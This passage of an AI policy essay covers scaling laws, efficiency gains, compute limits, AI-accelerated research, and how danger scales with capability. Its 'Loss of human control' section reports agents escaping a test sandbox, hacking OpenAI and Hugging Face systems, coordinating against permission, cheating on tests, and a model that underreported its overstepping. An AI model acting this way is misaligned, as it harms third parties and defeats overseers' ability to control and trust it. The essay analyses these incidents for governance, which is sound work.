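Magic also gave its models a short round of reinforcement learning and tested them on 400 competition math problems. The model that had matched DeepSeek's loss solved 31%, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A second Magic model, trained with ten times as much compute as the first, solved 72%. It used only about a sixth of DeepSeek's pre-training compute, and presumably far less reinforcement learning. The math results therefore support a saving of at least sixfold. The fiftyfold saving holds for predicting text, and nobody yet knows how much of it would remain after full training.

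The fiftyfold figure compares one company's methods with another's, so it isn't an annual rate. Magic estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2. But a regulator who assumed that efficiency improves by a steady factor of three for everyone would have missed a company like Magic, whose small team found its gains through tens of separate changes to the network, the training algorithm and the data.

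### Whether the gains depend on scale

Gains from efficiency and compute may be less separate than adding their doublings implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined earlier research that had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took small models, removed the main innovations of those years, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others, estimated from published work, for less than another tenfold. Together that is under 100-fold, which leaves over 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

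The researchers found much of the gain by training larger models. The biggest innovation of the period was the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage widens with scale. By extrapolating from these experiments, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

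Suppose an old training method's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a new method's falls with the power −0.06, and the two perform equally well in a small run. In a run 100 times larger, the old method would need about 2.5 times as much compute to match the new one. In a run 100 million times larger, it would need about 40 times as much. The new method would make little difference to a student with one graphics card but could save a large laboratory billions of dollars.

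If most progress is of this kind, the access effect is weaker than the threefold figure suggests, at least for very small developers. A cap on the size of training runs would also slow efficiency gains, because some inventions would never reach the scale at which they help. Magic's engineers had the reverse problem. Many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones, so they now test each idea at three sizes spanning a hundredfold range of compute. But a small company could afford to train the model that matched DeepSeek, so the threshold for benefiting from new methods can't be very high.

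### The falling price of a fixed ability

Most people who want a capable model will rent one, so the price of running it is what matters to them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 0.04 cents a question.

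The price of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach that score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

So business factors explain a good part of the 13-fold price drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) and Genewein and colleagues help separate these from engineering gains. Better algorithms make open models about three times cheaper to run each year, and better chips contribute a factor of 1.5. Together they account for a 4.5-fold drop, and the remaining factor of about three would come from more efficient serving, thinner profit margins and perhaps subsidies from investors. None of these figures measures how fast the compute needed for training falls. Someone who applied the 13-fold yearly price drop to training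 compute would expect a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to need 5×10^22 after three years, about 80 times less than in the example above.

AI hasn't become cheaper overall, even though each answer costs less, because people use the savings to buy more. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best models through a benchmark stayed flat or rose, even as it became cheap to match older scores.

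### Will small models catch up?

Diminishing returns could eventually remove the leaders' advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with a leader who also starts at $1,000 but multiplies the budget by 3.57 annually. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The loss of each follows the formula

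L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

where C is effective compute. At first the leader pulls ahead. But both losses are approaching the same floor of 1.7, so the leader soon runs out of room while the small developer is still improving. With these numbers the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, falls to 0.09 after ten, and to 0.03 after fifteen. By the tenth year the leader is spending about $340 million to stay 0.09 ahead of a rival with $1,000.

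The model's weak points include its assumptions that everyone gets new methods at the same time, that the methods work equally well at every scale, that both developers train on the same kind of text, and that loss is a fair measure of ability. If the exponent is nearer 0.057, as in OpenAI's 2020 study, the gap keeps growing for about ten years instead of three.

Even a small gap in loss can matter a lot in a long task, where one wrong step spoils the result. The leader's advantage lasted longer when Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks with several steps.

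Their own data were mixed. The best models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens were catching up with the frontier, but among models of a fixed size, which they used as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap with the frontier was constant or growing.

Evidence from 2026 supports the prediction for existing abilities but contradicts it for new ones. Prices have fallen sharply, and Magic matched a leading open base model for half a million dollars. At the frontier, however, OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses have been falling faster, with no sign yet of a floor. Companies also don't share their methods. In November, Anthropic withheld information about its research from the public because it could speed up other developers. GPT-6 Astra solved all 400 of Magic's competition problems, while Kimi K3, a strong open model, solved 75%.

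Gundlach and colleagues foresaw the main reason. They wrote that they were unsure about models trained with reinforcement learning or on AI-generated data, because such models no longer just imitate a fixed body of human text. Every frontier model of 2026 is trained in at least one of these ways.

### Reinforcement learning

The length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate also grew faster once reasoning models arrived in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may be limited to programming, mathematics and other work with easily checked answers, which is best suited to reinforcement learning.

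Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first. If it takes 1% of the compute of pre-training, a company can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to its bill. Once it takes as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the returns are poor as well. From charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, he worked out that compute for reinforcement learning must grow by twice as many powers of ten as compute for inference (running the trained model) to produce the same gain. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

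Both Ord's argument and *METR Time Horizons* implied that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown hadn't come by autumn 2026. Pre-training improved quickly that year, which may have hidden weaker returns from reinforcement learning. Ord's estimate also rests on an early model and a few mathematics problems, and better methods may have changed the slope since. Developers have not published the figures that would show whether either explanation is correct.

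### Inference

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) examines the effects of making AI models more capable through longer reasoning at inference. It distinguishes two uses of inference compute that have nearly opposite consequences.

Using more compute when customers run the model makes every answer more expensive, whereas a company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users. Each further gain also typically requires multiplying the compute. If the best performance takes $1,000 of computation per question, only a few people can have it, and the company can run far fewer copies of the model at once. A thief who stole the weights would still need a data centre to get full use out of them. This kind of scaling slows the spread of AI capabilities and gives power to whoever has the most chips.

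A company can also use inference compute internally to make training data. A model reasons at length about hard problems, the company keeps the good solutions, and the next model learns to reach them quickly. The company then repeats the process with the better model. These gains are stored in the weights, so anyone who obtains the weights gets the gains too. Ord worried that a company could make a lot of progress this way before outsiders noticed, because it would not have to release anything.

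How a developer balances training and inference depends on how many customers it has. Gundlach and colleagues adopt a simple theory in which the two are interchangeable, so a model with a tenth of the training compute performs as well if it uses ten times as much inference. Training at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 saves about $234 million. If each answer then costs ten cents instead of one, the saving is gone after 2.6 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users should therefore pay for the larger run, but a government agency or a criminal group with a thousand hard questions would do better with the smaller one. In practice, more inference can't always make up for less training, because it can't supply facts that a model never learned.

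### How long the inputs can keep growing

Effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years at the current rate. Genewein and colleagues think this might happen by the end of the decade without major obstacles, but they say the present approach might equally reach its limits by then.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that electricity would be the tightest physical limit, allowing training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030. The limits from chip production and data were somewhat higher. Starting from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, training runs that grew fourfold a year would reach the power limit in late 2029. So the trend could continue for a few more years if power stations and transmission lines are built on time.

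AI chips are getting more expensive even as output rises. The total computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom makes for Google and ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But The Signal (2026), a newsletter citing server makers who spoke to The Information, reports a price rise of roughly 17% for Nvidia's latest systems, enough to add at least $5 billion to the cost of a gigawatt data centre. Memory is also scarce. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Such shortages favour companies that ordered early and widen the gap between the United States and China, where Huawei's new data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest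 American one.

The supply of text also limits growth. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that people have put about 300 trillion tokens of usable text online. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion. If a developer keeps the balance from the 2022 scaling law, the text needed grows with the square root of compute, so the remaining ninefold increase in text allows about 83 times more compute, or roughly three years of growth. Training on the same text a few times would extend this, as would training on material that models generate, which already works well in mathematics and programming.

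Money may run out before electricity or training text does. Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on compute, and three more years of fourfold annual growth would take that to about $2.6 trillion. Investors have started to doubt this kind of growth. The PHLX index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall in early November to worries about financing, returns and political obstacles to new data centres. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, had already identified falling token prices as a threat, because companies that earn less from each answer must sell many more answers to pay for their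 chips.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A fall in share prices would not cancel existing chip orders, so any effect on training would take a year or more to appear. If growth in training compute then dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, while efficiency still tripled, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, or 28% fewer doublings a year.

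### AI that speeds up AI research

Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in compute if AI systems now help to find them. METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to find out how much the AI systems help. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

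Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the old rate, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

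If compute still grows fourfold a year and efficiency used to triple each year, Anthropic has gone from 3.6 doublings a year to about 7.2. Compute still supplies two of them, so its share has fallen from 56% to 28%, and efficiency would have to grow 36-fold a year to supply the rest. This calculation treats the index as a measure of effective compute, which is a big assumption, but it shows how much a doubling of the pace would reduce compute's share of the growth.

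Researchers would have to be working much faster still. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that for overall progress to double with compute growing as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. New methods need experiments as well as ideas, so if labour and experimental compute matter equally and the compute is fixed, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Each new idea also takes more work as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that the required increase in labour is about tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

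Other evidence suggests a smaller number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate is a minimum for an earlier date, so it doesn't strictly conflict with the tenfold one, but the two are far apart.

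Readers can't check METR's central finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The public part rests on the index, and the result varies with the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index also covers well-specified tasks, and models now get close to full marks on many of them.

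Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, progress can no longer be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview with steady progress before and after. The released models alone do allow that reading. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies this question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's staff had not expected a large speed-up either, so it is less likely that they saw what they hoped to see.

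A different objection accepts the acceleration and disputes the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives AI a 44% share, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but final training runs can be a small part of what a company spends on research, as Denain and Wu found for OpenAI.

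Tadepalli's case is plausible but unproven, because he infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives. His argument also leaves open what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the acceleration, even though much of it came from the added compute. Knowing compute's role is more useful to a regulator, because officials can count chips more easily than ideas.

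It is harder to say whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within that time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious and thinks the results count against the extreme view that extra research labour hardly helps without faster growth in compute. They don't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would stop the speed-up at several times today's pace. They also don't show what would happen to methods that only work at ever larger scales if training runs stopped growing.

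Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of freezing research compute. If AI multiplied research labour by ten, methods would improve ten times as fast if compute for experiments grew with it, but 3.5 times as fast if that compute were frozen. On Davidson's moderate view, there would also be a ceiling on research, beyond which more AI labour would add nothing.

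## Whether danger grows with capability

A stronger model isn't always more dangerous, because the danger also depends on who can use it. A model that can break into computer networks does little harm if only a careful security team can use it, while a much weaker model may do a lot of harm if a criminal gang uses it.

### The parts of danger

Danger here means the harm that people should expect from a model over some period. Roughly, it is a product of four things:

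danger = capability × access × propensity × weakness of defences

Capability is what a model can do. Access covers who can use it and what they want it for. Propensity is what it tends to do unprompted, such as cheating on a task or going beyond its instructions. Defences range from the filters around a chatbot to the locks on a laboratory. The user's intentions matter more than the model's propensity in deliberate misuse, and less in an accident.

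Bengio and colleagues similarly divide the risk of losing control of AI into capabilities, propensity and deployment environment. The deployment environment covers how critical the systems around the model are, what the model can access and what it has permission to do.

The other factors matter a great deal. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people a year try to use a model to commit a certain crime.

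| Situation | Get past the model's safeguards | Model can do the job | Get past outside defences | Successful crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 10% | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Stronger model, same safeguards | 10% | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Stronger model, better safeguards | 1% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Stronger model, no safeguards | 100% | 50% | 50% | 250 |

In this example, a fivefold gain in capability leads to anything from half as many crimes to fifty times as many.

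Scaling laws bear directly only on capability, and they are a loose guide even to that, because they predict loss, which is a poor guide to particular skills. An official can't learn from a training run's FLOP who will get the model or how well hospitals maintain their computers, which is one reason the researcher Sara Hooker objects to using compute as a sign of risk. The factors also affect each other. A more capable model may get around safeguards that stopped a weaker one, but it may also help defenders find their mistakes.

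### Cyberattack

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that they knew of no AI system that had carried out an entire real-world cyberattack by itself, a finding that was out of date within five months. At the time of the report, models lost track of long sequences of steps and needed human help to recover from simple errors.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of how quickly this length doubles went from every 8 months in November 2025 (2.8-fold growth a year) to every 4.7 months by February 2026 (5.9-fold). Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin.

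AISI also lets models attack two simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts inside them, so the results apply more to a neglected office network than to a bank's. Because the improvement came from a new version of an existing model, a regulator who tests only new models would have missed it.

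Cryptography provides more recent evidence. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Then, on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that three days earlier, three US agencies had said in a joint notice that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, had separately called the discoveries "a significant threat". The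 companies haven't named any of the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate.

Hacking ability is no longer confined to the largest models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration from the University of Toronto in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device.

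Defences have improved too. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public, and they are withholding their methods. The new post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already replacing its old cryptography. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber abilities, it also limited the strongest of them to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

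Defenders are at a disadvantage in adopting AI, though. Bengio and colleagues write that AI security tools lack standard quality checks, so organisations that need high reliability are slow to adopt them, while attackers can use whatever works. Attackers can also run an open model on their own machines, where no filter or account ban can stop them.

Stronger models have clearly made serious attacks easier to carry out, but it is unknown whether attackers or defenders have gained more from them so far. Crime figures don't settle the question. Bengio and colleagues cite one set of figures in which ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, but they think AI played a limited and probably secondary part. Their figures also predate the models that beat AISI's trend.

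### Biological misuse

Models contain a lot of knowledge about dangerous biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. Besides this knowledge, an attacker would need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill to make a weapon, and some experts think these are still serious obstacles for a beginner.

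Uplift studies try to measure the difference a model makes by comparing people who have access to it with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small, and their participants may not have resembled real attackers. A later study found that a model without its safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks related to acquiring a weapon. Researchers use stand-in tasks because testing the actual ones could break national law or international treaties.

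The link between danger and general capability is even weaker for specialised biological models. One survey in the report rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Developers are now connecting such tools to chatbots, so people with less training can use them.

AI companies have mostly responded by adding safeguards to their models, as several did in 2025. These safeguards are imperfect, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove many of them. Other defences work no matter which model an attacker uses. DNA synthesis companies can screen customers' orders. Better disease surveillance, broad antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air would help against both attacks and natural outbreaks.

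The evidence that models are becoming more knowledgeable is therefore much better than the evidence that they are becoming more dangerous. But these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the weak effects found in the early studies give little reassurance about the far stronger models of late 2026.

### Loss of human control

Bengio and colleagues also judged in February that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but that these abilities were still too weak for them to do so. In July, OpenAI's models showed a much more serious sign.

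OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet during internal tests of hacking ability. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. They were looking for ways to pass their tests, many of which no model had ever passed. Agents with separate tasks found ways to communicate and divided up the work, although OpenAI had not allowed this. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part.

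All four parts of danger contributed. The models were capable enough to find unknown security flaws, and the test environment contained something they could exploit. An earlier training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the main model more inclined to cheat. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses for the public. When it later tested the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company's current monitoring system would have raised the alarm over a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI has improved its monitoring since July, so this may overstate how well the system it had then could have worked.

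The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents played a smaller part. An inspector looking only at size probably would not have known which model to worry about.

Other organisations had milder incidents. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also hacked other companies during tests, in that case because of human error. In an incident at AISI, staff had deliberately turned off some safeguards and given the models internet access, and they weren't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

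Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined sometimes cheated in tests, doing something forbidden or outside its task to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Later OpenAI models were worse in some respects. In September, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

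OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, says this was because the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done. The two faults are more dangerous together, because people find it harder to stop a model from overstepping if it doesn't report doing so. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it.

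These results leave it unclear whether bad propensities grow with capability. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in how people reward them. But the comparisons from 2026 cover only a few models, mostly from one company, and training can push propensity either way. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, it behaved better than its predecessor. Capability has a more certain effect on the consequences of bad behavior. A weak model that cheats spoils a test, whereas these agents broke into another company.

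### The normal-technology view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of the danger depends on how people use AI, a view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world, rather than a separate species with its own aims. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

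They separate the invention of a method from its use. A laboratory may produce a remarkable model in a few months, but hospitals, banks and courts need years to redesign their work, train staff and satisfy regulators before they can rely on it. At each step, people can decide what the AI may do. Misuse also depends on context that the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email may come from a salesperson or a fraudster, so fraud may be easier to stop with a spam filter or a bank's security checks than in the model itself. If this is right, regulators who already supervise medicine or finance can handle much of the danger where it arises, without worldwide control over training.

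The events of 2026 contradict part of this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test, so slow adoption offered no protection, and regulators of hospitals and banks had no part in the decision to run them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a field such as hacking. They now consider cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out by themselves.

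Other parts of their view held up better. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI's finding about its missing safeguards supports this. Their account also still fits biology well, because a model's advice doesn't remove the need for materials and laboratory skill. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they still held that human and organisational change would limit its pace. They want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, to become central to AI policy.

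Kapoor and Narayanan also find it reassuring that the rogue agents became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the incident to the Morris Worm of 1988. The worm, a student's experiment, infected a tenth of the machines on the internet and prompted institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks.

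This comfort is only partly justified. OpenAI's timeline begins on May 12, when an agent left an unauthorised message. The alert that led to the full investigation came 68 days later, on July 19. A team at the company had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't understand its significance. Clumsy agents went largely unrecognised for that long at one of the best-equipped AI companies in the world, and incident counts leave out any that nobody notices.

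The normal-technology view is still a good guide for biology and most everyday uses of AI, but a poor one for hacking by autonomous agents, which can do damage as soon as a developer runs them with too little protection.

### How long society has to adapt

Even where capability brings danger, society may have time to prepare before an ability spreads from the leading developers to everyone else. In the meantime, those developers can warn governments, and defenders can use the strongest models to repair their systems before attackers have comparable models.

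That period has become short for hacking. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months, and AISI later found a smaller gap. AISI warns that open models may not match the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. With the 2025 lag, they would reach Mythos Preview's April 2026 level between October 2026 and February 2027. In August, OpenAI expected that many other models, including open ones, would soon be as capable as those in the Hugging Face incident.

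In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries also warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks "is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). More than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

Open models' lag behind the best models can shrink even if the ratio between their abilities stays the same. Suppose open models can always manage tasks half as long as those the best models manage. If task length doubles every 8 months, open models are 8 months behind; if it doubles every 4.7 months, they are 4.7 months behind. On present evidence, half a year is a reasonable planning figure for the lag in hacking ability. Stolen weights or a successful way around a model's safeguards could end that lag at once.

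Half a year is not much time to replace the internet's cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves until the middle of 2027, almost seven months after their statement, though critical systems should be ready sooner. Both are rich companies with excellent engineers, and they knew about the weaknesses before anyone else. A small hospital or water company will start later and take longer. Defenders who learn about an ability only when a model goes on sale also lose the months its developer spent testing it. Keeping a method secret helps as long as attackers don't have it, but it leaves most defenders with only general advice.

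The period has a different length for each kind of harm. Knowledge of biology may spread about as quickly as hacking skill, but attackers also need materials, which gives society extra time that it needs because better ventilation and new drugs take years. For loss of control there may be no such period, since the first developer with a dangerous ability is also the first to run the model. The July accident happened at the frontier, before anyone else had the model.

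### Smooth growth or steps

The danger from hacking seems to have risen in steps, even though models' skill grew more smoothly. AISI's measure of task length rose steadily until the spring of 2026, when two models jumped above the trend. AISI doesn't know whether this was a single break or the start of a faster trend. An attack succeeds only if every part of it is done, so a model that can do nine-tenths of the work is useful mainly to someone who can do the rest, while a model that can do all of it also lets unskilled people attack. Some of the largest steps in danger come from people's decisions, such as publishing a model's weights or testing it without the usual controls.

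*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), proposes a deliberately stepped scale of warning levels for loss of control. Level 0 means there are no signs, Level 1 means signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that agree. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), IST put three of the summer's incidents at Level 2. It also asked whether the leading laboratories had crossed a shared threshold of capability, since similar incidents came to light at more than one of them within weeks.

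Each pattern would call for a different kind of rule. If danger rose smoothly with capability, duties could rise gradually too, and a threshold would be a matter of convenience because a model just below it would be almost as dangerous as one just above. If danger didn't depend on capability at all, rules about strong models would be pointless and governments should regulate particular uses instead. If danger rises in steps, it is important to test a model and have protections ready before each step, because a regulator who waits for gradual warning signs may get none.

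The idea that danger rises in steps fits hacking best, and probably fits loss of control too, but nobody has measured how danger grows with capability in biology. The steps come at different levels of capability for different harms, so no single compute threshold can capture them all. Rules for hacking and loss of control would need to start applying during development, because July's damage was done before any release. There is more room in biology for controls on materials and laboratories, which work whether the advice came from a frontier model, a small specialised one or a textbook.

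## Whether the rules must be international

Rules that apply before a model's release must bind its developer, wherever the developer works. A national law can bind developers working in that country. Whether national laws are enough depends on where the harm occurs, how easily developers can move, and what happens to a country that slows development while its rivals don't.

### Where national rules fall short

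Governments mostly weigh harms and benefits to their own countries. If a dangerous model harmed people everywhere equally, a country with 4% of the world's population would bear 4% of the harm but might collect most of the profits and taxes, so its government would have too little reason to be careful. Harm from AI can easily cross borders, because people anywhere can download an open model, and computer worms and engineered viruses spread between countries.

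Companies may also move to wherever the rules are weakest. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares this to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. Governments can encourage such moves by offering lax rules to attract investment. Lancieri's *AI regulation* treats both countries and companies as strategic players that use regulation to protect their own interests.

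A frontier developer can't move as easily as a ship, though. It needs a huge data centre, and governments can refuse to license the chips for export. A law can also cover every model sold in a country, wherever the developer trained it, as the EU's AI Act does. But a country has much less control over a model that a foreign company builds and uses only internally.

Rivalry between countries can weaken national rules even if no company moves abroad. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every task) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a ban by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz,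 quoted in Lawfare, wants America to beat China by out-innovating it, without European-style regulation. If every government reasons this way, all may end up with weaker rules than they would like.

### Which policies gain most from cooperation

International agreements are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for policies that need them. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) judged nine policy areas by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate. They are cross-border externalities (effects on people in other countries), regulatory arbitrage (companies exploiting the gaps between countries' rules), uneven governance capacity (some governments lack the staff or skills to regulate) and interoperability (the need for countries' rules and systems to work together).

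| Strong benefits from international rules | Lower or mixed benefits |
|---|---|
| Oversight of companies that provide computing power | Data privacy |
| Content provenance, such as labels showing that AI made an image | Data provenance, or where training data came from |
| Model evaluations | Chip distribution |
| Incident monitoring | Bias mitigation |
| Risk management protocols | |

Incident monitoring is an easy case for international rules. An escaped agent in one country may attack a company in another, a small government may have nobody who can investigate, and investigators can compare incidents only if everyone reports them in a similar way. Bias depends more on each country's own laws and social groups. The result for chips is more surprising, since proposals for global control usually rely on chips. One possible reason is that the few countries along the chip supply chain could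 act without a worldwide agreement. The Centre for Future Generations, a partner in the study, recommends national rules or less international coordination for the areas in the right-hand column.

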